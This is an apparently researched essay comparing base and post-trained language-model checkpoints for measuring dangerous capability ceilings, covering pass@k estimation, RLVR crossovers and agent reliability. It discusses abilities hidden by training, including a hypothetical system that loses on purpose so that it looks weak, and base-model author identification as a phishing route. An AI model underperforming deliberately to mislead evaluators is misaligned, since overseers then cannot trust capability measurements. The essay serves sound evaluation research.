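# Base or Post-Trained: Which Checkpoint to Test When Measuring a Language Model's Capability Ceiling

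## Model checkpoints, capability ceilings and pass@k

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it ordinarily does for its users. Developers and outside testers evaluate language models to learn how well they write software or solve mathematical problems, and whether they could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. For dangerous capabilities, the best result matters more than the average, because a person with bad intentions can try many times and keep whatever works. A developer usually has several versions of a model to test, because training proceeds in stages and the developer can save the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at any point. Each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints from the same training process can score very differently on the same test, so anyone measuring the most a model can do must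 first choose a checkpoint.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the training data and the weights from every stage, so an outsider can compare all the checkpoints. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.6% when it had only learned from example answers, 74.6% after preference training, and 71.6% as the finished reasoning model. On the 2025 contest the same checkpoints scored 57.6%, 62.7% and 64.6%, so the finished model did best. Repeat runs of the 2024 test typically differed by about half a point, which makes the three-point drop from the preference-trained checkpoint to the finished model hard to attribute to sampling luck, though each contest has only 30 problems. The comparison has no score for the checkpoint from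 before any of this training, because the team tested it on a separate set of benchmarks. All of these figures are average success rates for a single attempt, so they don't show how each checkpoint would do with a hundred attempts per problem and someone to pick out the right answer.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model processes a very large body of text (5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3), and training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. This applies equally to all the text, including wrong solutions on forums and right ones in textbooks. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter run on selected material. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and included instruction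 data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined score on mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over this run, then fell to 54.4 after another run that extended the length of text it can handle.

Strictly, a base model is the checkpoint after pretraining and any mid-training, but before any later training. The Olmo 3 base model has already been through mid-training, so its samples partly reflect the mid-training recipe rather than web text alone.

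All training after the base checkpoint is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. SFT works the same way as pretraining, but it rewards the model for closely matching answers that someone has judged worth imitating. The Olmo 3 team assembled about 2.3 million examples for its reasoning model, and many of the answers were generated by other models such as DeepSeek R1.

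Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected answers from a model about one-fiftieth the size. The training signal is the difference between the two answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning a development checkpoint directly on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training the same checkpoint on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

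The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores the model's own answers. In the Olmo 3 version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. For mathematics, a program gives an answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the problem has no effect, so the team filters out such groups. RLVR pushes up the expected score of one attempt and gives no extra reward for a second route to the same right answer.

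Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is often part of other post-training stages. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of data for it: demonstrations, in which the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and comparisons, in which the harmless answer of a pair is preferred. Both fit into the stages above, and the Olmo team put them there. Roughly 90,000 of the 2.3 million SFT examples and 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs come from safety datasets. The reward here is for declining harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. An evaluator therefore can't count on finding a checkpoint with all of the useful post-training and none of the refusals, and someone would have to make one.

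### What papers mean by "base"

The order above is common but far from universal. The Olmo team also applied RLVR to the base model without any SFT or preference training first, and called the result RL-Zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes a published base model through eight stages and names each intermediate checkpoint after the stage that produced it. This practice is worth copying because checkpoint names elsewhere are confusing.

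Many papers use "base" for whatever model their own training run began from. "Starting checkpoint" is a better name, because that model has often been post-trained already. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base, although it had already been trained to follow instructions. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, applies the word in several comparisons to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model, meaning a small model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek R1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set off much of the present debate with experiments that used both true base models and post-trained ones. Their mathematics runs start from true base models, while their code runs start from one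 instruction-tuned model and one distilled model, because RLVR straight from a base model tends to be unstable on code. They state this plainly, but a reader who remembers only the paper's conclusion about "the base model" will apply it more broadly than the code experiments justify.

"Base" can refer to different checkpoints within one model family. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes a "shared base" that includes SFT on reasoning examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses "Base" for the Olmo 3 checkpoint before any SFT.

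Comparing a starting checkpoint with the model trained from it measures only the effect of that one training run, because both models share the effects of any earlier post-training. Zhai and colleagues found that their instruction-tuned starting checkpoint solved 77 of 100 questions requiring two linked searches, given 64 attempts at each, and that the version trained further with reinforcement learning solved 81. That is evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned model. The comparison doesn't show whether the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B would have done better or worse than both.

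### A ceiling holds for a stated budget

A model's best performance depends on how it is trained and how many attempts it gets, so very different scores can all be valid measures of what it can do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without special training on code solved none of them in one attempt. After training on public code, it solved 28.8%, and further training on correct standalone functions raised this to 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, and the tests used to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%.

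A capability ceiling should therefore be defined as the best performance obtainable from a model under a stated budget of sampling, tools and further training. The budget covers the number of attempts and also the token limit, the maximum length of one response, because evaluators mark an answer as wrong if the limit cuts it off. Yang found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the limit on 30.6% of its responses when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, and on 5.6% when it was about 32,000. For models that use tools, the number of rounds of interaction matters too. Zhai and colleagues give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find out who the director is before it can search for their nationality, so if it may search only once per attempt, it can't look up the answer however many attempts it gets. They therefore define success by both the number of attempts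 and the number of rounds allowed in each.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, sampling or fine-tuning. For dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends matching the effort a motivated bad actor would plausibly put in. This seems right in principle but is hard to apply. The paper acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve the score, so how much elicitation is enough remains an open question.

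Any one test therefore gives a lower bound. A working exploit shows that the model can produce one, but a failure shows only that this checkpoint failed with these prompts, tools and attempts. Google DeepMind's paper cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, largely by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound for this reason and leaving a safety margin above it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the performance is only a claim about a testing configuration.

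Zhai and colleagues formally define a model's "capability boundary" to include any task it would eventually solve, given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes nearly every task, because a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero, so every finite answer has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce the right reasoning after an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 100-token answer at random is 1 in 10^500. (Common sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, which makes some answers impossible, but then the boundary depends on the setting.) Without a limit on attempts, the definition doesn't separate a good model from a random number generator. In practice both groups stop at a finite number, 64 attempts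 for Zhai and colleagues and up to 1,024 for Yue and colleagues, and their results are informative because of those limits.

### How pass@k works

The usual measure of performance over many attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts solves a task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@1 is the one-attempt success rate. If an attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the task contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average.

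The formula makes rare successes count for a lot, up to a point which the size of k determines:

| Success rate per attempt | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.34 |

If a model solves one task at a rate of 0.01 per attempt and another at 0.0001, it will fail both nearly every time in a one-attempt test. With 256 attempts at each, its chance of solving the task at least once is 0.92 for the first and about 0.025 for the second. A stage of training that lowers a task's rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore barely changes pass@1 on that task but greatly reduces pass@256.

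When results are averaged over tasks, pass@1 alone doesn't determine pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%. If the first model instead always solved 60% of the tasks, it would lead on one attempt and trail by about 40 points on ten. Yue and colleagues reported a pass@k crossover of this shape between RLVR-trained models and their starting checkpoints.

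An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from samples. The direct method is to draw k attempts per task and see whether any succeeds, but this is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c that are correct, and compute for each task

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the n on file, that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model gets 3 attempts right out of 200 and the evaluator wants pass@100. The fraction reduces to (100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198), about 0.12, so the estimate is about 0.88.

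Putting the observed rate of 3/200, or 0.015, into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.985^100, or about 0.78, which is ten points below Chen and colleagues' estimate. This shortcut amounts to drawing from the 200 saved attempts with replacement, so the same failure can appear several times in one set. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average and show that the shortcut gives values that are too low, with some of the gap remaining even when n is more than five times k. The gap also shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator who used the shortcut and sampled one checkpoint more heavily than another could find a difference between them where none exists.

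Even the correct estimator is based on little information when successes are very rare, so an estimate of zero at large k is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the estimator returns zero for every k up to 200. Yet a model with a true success rate of nearly 0.015 would still fail all 200 attempts about one time in twenty, and it would solve the task within 100 attempts more than three times out of four.

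Results also depend on sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from its most likely tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Comparing two checkpoints at the same temperature may therefore favor one of them.

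### Why pass@k needs a reliable checker

A pass@k score is a lower bound on capability only if the attempts the checker accepts are correct. Pass@k credits a task if the checker accepts any of k attempts, so raising k makes both rare successes and rare checker errors more likely to count. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of a model's failed attempts, a task the model can't do at all will appear solved at k = 256 with probability 0.92.

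HumanEval had this problem, with fewer than eight tests per task on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded the tests about eightyfold and corrected faulty reference solutions. Scores fell by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and up to 28.9% at pass@100. One would expect the larger drop at large k if some of the extra successes were wrong programs that passed the original tests.

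In mathematics the checker usually compares only the final answer, so a lucky guess can pass. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right and, as the table shows, 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning by hand. Among AIME 2024 problems that their base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they could judge six, and five of those had at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning. For the RLVR-trained model it was four of six. On this very small sample, guessing explains only a minor part of their result.

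Whether a person could obtain the result that pass@k measures also depends on having a checker. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that has the tests. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score from 100 attempts dropped from 77.5% to 44.5%. An attacker who can run each candidate exploit against a copy of the target has something close to the oracle. For someone with a hundred conflicting laboratory protocols and no way to test them, pass@100 overstates how much the model helps.

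There are three main positions on which checkpoint to test. The first is to test the base model, because repeated sampling from it may find solutions that post-training has made too rare to find in practice. The second is to test the deployed, post-trained checkpoint, because it usually succeeds far more often per attempt and is the model people will use. The third is to train a checkpoint for the test, such as a helpful-only model that follows instructions but has not learned to refuse, and to report its results beside those of the others.

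## The case for testing the base model

Post-training rewards some behaviours and discourages others, so a test of the finished model partly measures what its developer wanted users to see. The case for testing the base model is that an ability can survive this training but stop showing up in tests. A few reports support this by describing things that base models do and chat models rarely do. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which base models solved more problems than post-trained ones when both had many attempts.

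### Abilities that training hides

Suppose a developer trains a chess program on feedback from human players, who reward it for giving them a close game and penalise it whenever it beats them. The finished program will nearly always lose. Chess ratings depend on results, so an evaluator will rate it far below the version from before the feedback training. But the program still has a great deal of chess knowledge. To give a beginner and a master equally close games, it has to estimate its opponent's strength and recognise winning moves well enough to avoid them. An evaluator who also rated the earlier version would see at once that something was wrong.

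Refusal training changes which answers a model gives, but it may leave most of what produced the old answers in place. If a developer trained a language model to stop talking about arithmetic, few people would expect it to forget how to add. On this view, an evaluator should assume that the deployed model has any ability found in the base model, at least until someone can inspect the network's internals well enough to show that the ability is gone. This rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, because training may have erased the ability, but for dangerous capabilities a false alarm is usually better than a missed ability.

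An ability hidden behind an outright refusal is easy to notice, because a language model normally declines requests openly. The chess program is more worrying because a lost game looks just like weak play. Likewise, if a model gives a vague answer to a question about growing a pathogen, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to be unhelpful on the subject.

However, this argument applies mainly to abilities that developers discourage, such as help with weapons or cybercrime. Developers want their models to be good at programming, mathematics and long practical tasks, so most post-training resembles teaching the chess program to win. Testing the base model can also miss skill gained during post-training. A chess program that practises giving close games to players of every standard may become stronger while its rating keeps falling, and testing the earlier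 version would show only the skill it had before that practice.

### Abilities that appear when a model continues a text

A chat model replies to its user as an assistant, whereas a base model continues whatever text the user supplies. Some abilities may appear mainly when a model is continuing text, and the best-known example is guessing who wrote a passage. In one second-hand account, a writer used the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate a conversation about something he was drafting, and the simulated speaker kept insisting, correctly, that the writer was the draft's author. In another, a fairly well-known programmer prompted the same model with two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it generated a link to the repository that held her drafts, with her name in it. Someone who tried the base version of Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B found that it could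 identify a blogger but repeatedly added extra letters to the blogger's handle.

Pretraining plausibly teaches a model to identify who wrote a text, even though no one intended it to. What comes next in a document depends partly on who is writing, so a model that can infer the author from the opening paragraphs will predict the rest more accurately. Chat training may then discourage the model from using that inference. Developers train chat models to avoid claims they can't support, and naming a stranger from two paragraphs looks like such a claim.

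The format of a test can also matter for more ordinary skills, such as chess. Most of the chess in a model's training data is probably in standard notation, which is little more than a list of moves. A base model that continues such a list is doing what it did throughout pretraining. A chat model asked to discuss a position has to apply the same skill in a format where it has seen much less chess.

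Author inference also matters for security. An attacker could use it to connect someone's public writing with a private account, then use what the account reveals to win that person's trust. A test of a model's phishing ability might check whether it can research a target and build a convincing fake website, but it wouldn't cover this route unless the test's designers already knew about it. This is a reason to let people explore base models without a fixed list of tasks. They may find abilities that deserve a proper test, and some of these may become more important in later models.

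The evidence is anecdotal. People remember the striking successes, and nobody seems to have counted the failures. Neither GPT-4 account includes a run of the chat version on the same draft. Both authors were also fairly well known, which may have made them much easier to identify than an ordinary person. A better test would collect unpublished passages from many authors, give the same passages to the base and chat versions, and count the correct names in a fixed number of samples. The anecdotes make it plausible that base models can identify authors, but they are weak evidence that post-training makes models worse at it.

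### Problems that the base model solves in many attempts

The quantitative evidence for testing the base model comes from experiments by Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that another group had trained by RLVR on two standard sets of mathematics problems, with a reward only for correct answers. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They also tested two other RLVR-trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

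Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. The temperature was 0.6 and the token limit was 16,384. The models made 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME. Leaving out worked examples disadvantages base models, because examples show them what kind of text to continue. Without examples, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This probably exaggerates how much RLVR improved the score on a single attempt. It also makes the base models' results at large k more impressive, since they overcame the disadvantage through repeated sampling alone.

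The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually passed them too.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves to see how the two measures change during training. They used GRPO, a method similar to the Olmo 3 team's, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate set of competition problems.

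| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

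Between step 150 and step 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, so most of the later improvement was specific to the problems the model had trained on. At k = 256, the trained model trailed the base model on held-out problems by less than a point at step 150 and by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems, at step 450. The shortfall in this run therefore came mainly from continuing to train on a small set of problems after pass@1 on new ones had nearly levelled off.

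Yue and colleagues measure how much room for improvement RLVR leaves by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems, the gap was above 40 points for each of six RLVR algorithms, and they conclude that current algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can do. Most of that gap comes from comparing one attempt with 256, so it is a reason to sample more, whichever checkpoint is under test, rather than a reason to test the base model. The GRPO-trained model, for example, scored 25.1% on one attempt and 68.3% on 256, only 0.8 points below the base model's 69.1% on 256.

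Training a model to solve problems can make some of them harder for it to solve. Yue and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in RLVR, the model learns from its own answers, which follow patterns learned in pretraining. An answer that departs far from these patterns is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training mostly makes correct answers that already fit them more common.

With their settings, training could easily miss a rare solution. They sampled 8 answers per problem and used 128 problems per batch. If each training step took one batch, 450 steps would visit each of the 2,000 problems about 29 times and produce about 230 answers to it. If the model solved a problem once in a thousand attempts, and that rate stayed the same, it would have about a one in five chance of producing even one correct answer during the whole run. Without a correct answer, training would never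 reward the solution, and updates from other problems could lower the model's success rate on this one.

None of the training changes tested removed the crossover, though some affected the scores. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly raised pass@k at large k. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the starting checkpoint left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range.

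### Whether the base model's successes are real

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses on benchmarks besides AIME. They read the successful answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the 25 such problems for the base model, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning, as did 23 of 25 for the trained model. In a similar check on problems with images, the figure was 7 of 8 for both models. On AIME, they also removed the problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 problems still followed a similar pattern. These checks don't settle the worry about lucky guessing on AIME, but the base model's rare successes on GSM8K do seem to be genuine.

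On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The paper also lists results for about fifty coding problems. The starting checkpoint solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

The histograms of success rates show a similar trade-off on Minerva. After training, there were more problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on almost every attempt and fewer that it solved around 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more that it never solved. Its average rose mostly because it became reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes.

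Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the base models. Their test uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. If a model assigns probability P to each token given the ones before it, the perplexity of a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P over all T tokens)

Low perplexity means that the text is easy for the model to predict. The researchers drew 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from the base model and 16 from the trained one, then calculated the base model's perplexity on both sets. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable answers. This suggests that RLVR had taught the trained model to write in a way the base model was already likely to write.

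This test deserves less weight than the others, partly because the sample is small and partly because perplexity averages over the whole answer, which can hide a single step that the base model would almost never take. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the answer would still look ordinary on this measure.

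The base model still came out ahead when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to make it less repetitive, which suggests that repetitiveness alone doesn't explain the crossover. They matched the two models' entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On AMC23, another mathematics contest, the base model's entropy was 0.47 at a temperature of 0.6, while the trained model's was 0.22. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy up to 0.47 and improved its pass@k slightly. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, good and bad, so it can't be relied on to bring back the particular solutions that training made rare.

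### How far the upper bound holds

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on the reasoning of a model trained from it by current RLVR methods, but their data support a weaker conclusion. If the bound held, an evaluator with a large enough sampling budget could find the most the trained model can do by testing only the base model.

Some of the study's own trained models scored above the supposed bound. At k = 256, each of the six algorithms produced a model that beat the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The Reinforce++ model also led on both the training problems and the held-out ones. These leads are small, and a proper statistical test might show that they are noise, but several of the base model's leads in the same comparison are just as small.

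The number of attempts also limits what the experiments can show. Either model may have a small chance of solving a problem it failed 1,024 times. That many attempts is plenty for most evaluators, but it can't establish a bound that is supposed to hold for any number of attempts.

All the models were small by the standards of leading developers, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training runs were modest. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with much more RLVR could eventually overtake the base model. The tasks were also short, with the model writing one answer and a checker marking it. Many tests of dangerous capabilities require a model to use tools over many steps, which base models tend to do badly.

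The crossover also appeared on code and images. But those runs began from post-trained checkpoints, so the results support testing the checkpoint from just before RLVR rather than the original base model.

The proposed bound applies only to RLVR. In the same paper, a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model scored above its base model across the whole range of k. Many deployed models, including Olmo 3, have had some training of this kind. For these models, even a thorough test of the base checkpoint could miss abilities that later training added.

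## The case for testing the post-trained model

Many of the abilities that evaluators want to measure are ones that developers train for. Building a large piece of software takes dozens of steps, and at each one the model has to choose an action, use a tool correctly and keep track of the goal. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this directly, but post-training often does, because companies sell models that can carry out long practical tasks. Training meant to make a model better at software is unlikely to suppress that skill. Even an attack on a network draws mostly on programming and system administration, which developers work hard to improve. The post-trained checkpoint should therefore usually do better than the base model, except on tasks that developers want their models to refuse.

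Most outsiders can use only the deployed checkpoint of a closed model, not its base version, so a solution that appears once in a thousand base-model samples is of no use to them. This matters less when the weights are public or stolen, because whoever holds them can choose how to prompt the model and can train it further.

### What a base model needs from its tester

Testers use few-shot prompting to show a base model what kind of text to continue, putting examples of answered questions before the real one. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this as the standard way to evaluate base models.

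Few-shot prompting suits short questions. For a long task, each example has to show someone working through the whole task, including commands, error messages and changes of plan. A few such examples can fill much of a model's context window, and they may have little in common with the next task. The lecture also points out that popular benchmarks follow the training practices of their time, and that current ones increasingly consist of whole tasks done with tools. A base model's low score on such a benchmark is therefore partly due to format, and a defender of base-model testing could reply that better prompting would close the gap with the post-trained model.

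*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives some evidence on this. METR compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4: the base model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. All three ran in the same simple scaffold, a program that carries out the commands or Python code the model writes. METR rewrote the base model's prompt to include a demonstration of an agent at work.

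The test had 195 tasks from 12 families. Some involved repairing a faulty server or building a small website, while others were hard science questions or rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The base model succeeded on 5% of tasks, give or take 2 points, and the June 2023 version on 30%, give or take 6. METR found that this improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent.

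METR then tried to improve the June version further with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model for following instructions and basic agent work before evaluating it. It also tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once this has been done competently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had earlier estimated that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But that estimate covers prompting and scaffolding as well as fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate what post-training contributes.

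The gap of 25 points probably overstates the base model's disadvantage. METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model and expected more work to improve its score. It also screened some task families with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later post-trained model, and dropped those where the agent had no success. This would tend to exclude any tasks that only a base model could do. Question answering and estimation made up about 60% of the weight, and the two cybersecurity tasks only 2%, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities.

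The averages also don't show how the base model would have done with more attempts. Seven attempts at each task would have raised its score to 30% if it had a 5% chance on every task, but would have added nothing if it always solved the same few.

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the size of the gap may have changed since. Some developers now include instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training, as the Olmo team did, which should make their base models easier to use as agents. Post-training for agent work has also grown. A raw base model seems unlikely to beat its post-trained version on long tasks in a single attempt, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how far behind it would be today.

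### Why reliability matters so much in long tasks

If a base model succeeds half as often as its post-trained version on short problems, a tester can compensate by sampling more, but the gap grows very quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. One attempt at the whole task then succeeds with probability p^n.

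With ten steps at 0.9 each, that is 35%. At 0.5 each it is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,024. The number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p^n), rounded up:

| Steps in the task | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 710 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | about 727,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 135 | about 8 × 10^14 |

At METR's limit of 500,000 tokens per attempt, 710 attempts could use up to 355 million tokens. Someone would also need a checker to find the one success among hundreds of failures. Against a live target, repeated attempts might not be possible, since the first failed break-in could alert the defenders. For long tasks, a difference in reliability can therefore determine whether a model can do the task at all within any realistic budget.

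The same arithmetic suggests that the crossover Yue and colleagues reported on short problems may matter less when evaluating agents. Suppose a base model succeeds half the time on every kind of step that tasks can require. Post-training raises the success rate to 0.9 on 98% of those kinds and reduces it to zero on the other 2%. On single steps, the base model overtakes the trained one at six attempts because it can still solve the kinds that the trained model can't. Now suppose each task consists of ten steps drawn at random. About 82% of tasks (0.98^10) contain only steps the trained model can still do, and it solves nearly all of those within ten attempts. The base model needs about 1,740 attempts to solve more than 82% of tasks. These numbers are invented, but they show how a post-trained model could trail its base model on short problems at a modest k and still be far ahead on long tasks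 at any practical k.

However, the calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that one bad step ruins the whole attempt. A model may detect that a command failed and try something else. If it detected every failure and retried each failed step once, a success rate of 0.5 per step would become 0.75, and the success rate on a ten-step task would rise from 0.1% to 5.6%. Post-training can reward detecting and repairing mistakes, so retries may help the trained model more than the base model. But because models can recover from mistakes, multiplying an agent's scores on short tasks is not enough to work out its success rate on long ones.

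A checker helps much more if it works at every step. If someone can test each step separately and redo only the ones that failed, ten steps with a 0.5 chance of success each take 20 tries on average, and ten steps with a 0.9 chance take about 11. The base model's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of several hundred to less than two. METR's strongest agent did this in part by choosing among eight actions at a time, although it chose with a model trained on human ratings rather than a test of whether each action worked. Programmers can often test a program part by part, whereas a person following an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may learn that step two went wrong only when the final product fails. The argument from reliability is therefore strongest for long tasks that give little feedback along the way.

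### Whether training brings new problems within reach

Reliability alone would be enough reason to test the post-trained checkpoint. Post-training may also let a model solve problems that its starting checkpoint wouldn't solve even with many attempts. The clearest support for this claim comes from distillation.

Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. DeepSeek made this distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on long pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek R1. Oat-Zero, which another group trained from the same base model by RLVR, lost its lead over the base model at large k.

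This makes sense, because distillation gives a model solutions from outside its own attempts, including ones it might not have found in a million samples. The comparison doesn't show whether the model learned new mathematics or mainly learned to write at length and check its work. Either way, sampling the base model would have underestimated what the distilled model could do.

It is less clear how far this applies to the most capable models, since the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Its developer can still train it on answers written by human experts, or on answers that an earlier model found using many attempts and a checker. Distillation matters more for small open models, which anyone can fine-tune on a stronger model's output.

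Zhai and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning on a search task expands what an agent can do. Their test had 100 problems in each of three categories: mathematics without tools, questions needing two independent searches, and questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. They trained two models from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint on the same 200 search questions. One learned by imitating worked examples built from the dataset's notes on which passages contain the answer. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

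With 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches in each, the models solved the following numbers of problems:

| Category | Starting checkpoint | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On linked searches, the starting checkpoint scored 36.3% with one attempt, against 33.5% for the reinforcement-learning model. The reinforcement-learning model took the lead at around four attempts and ended four points ahead. Yue and colleagues found the opposite crossover.

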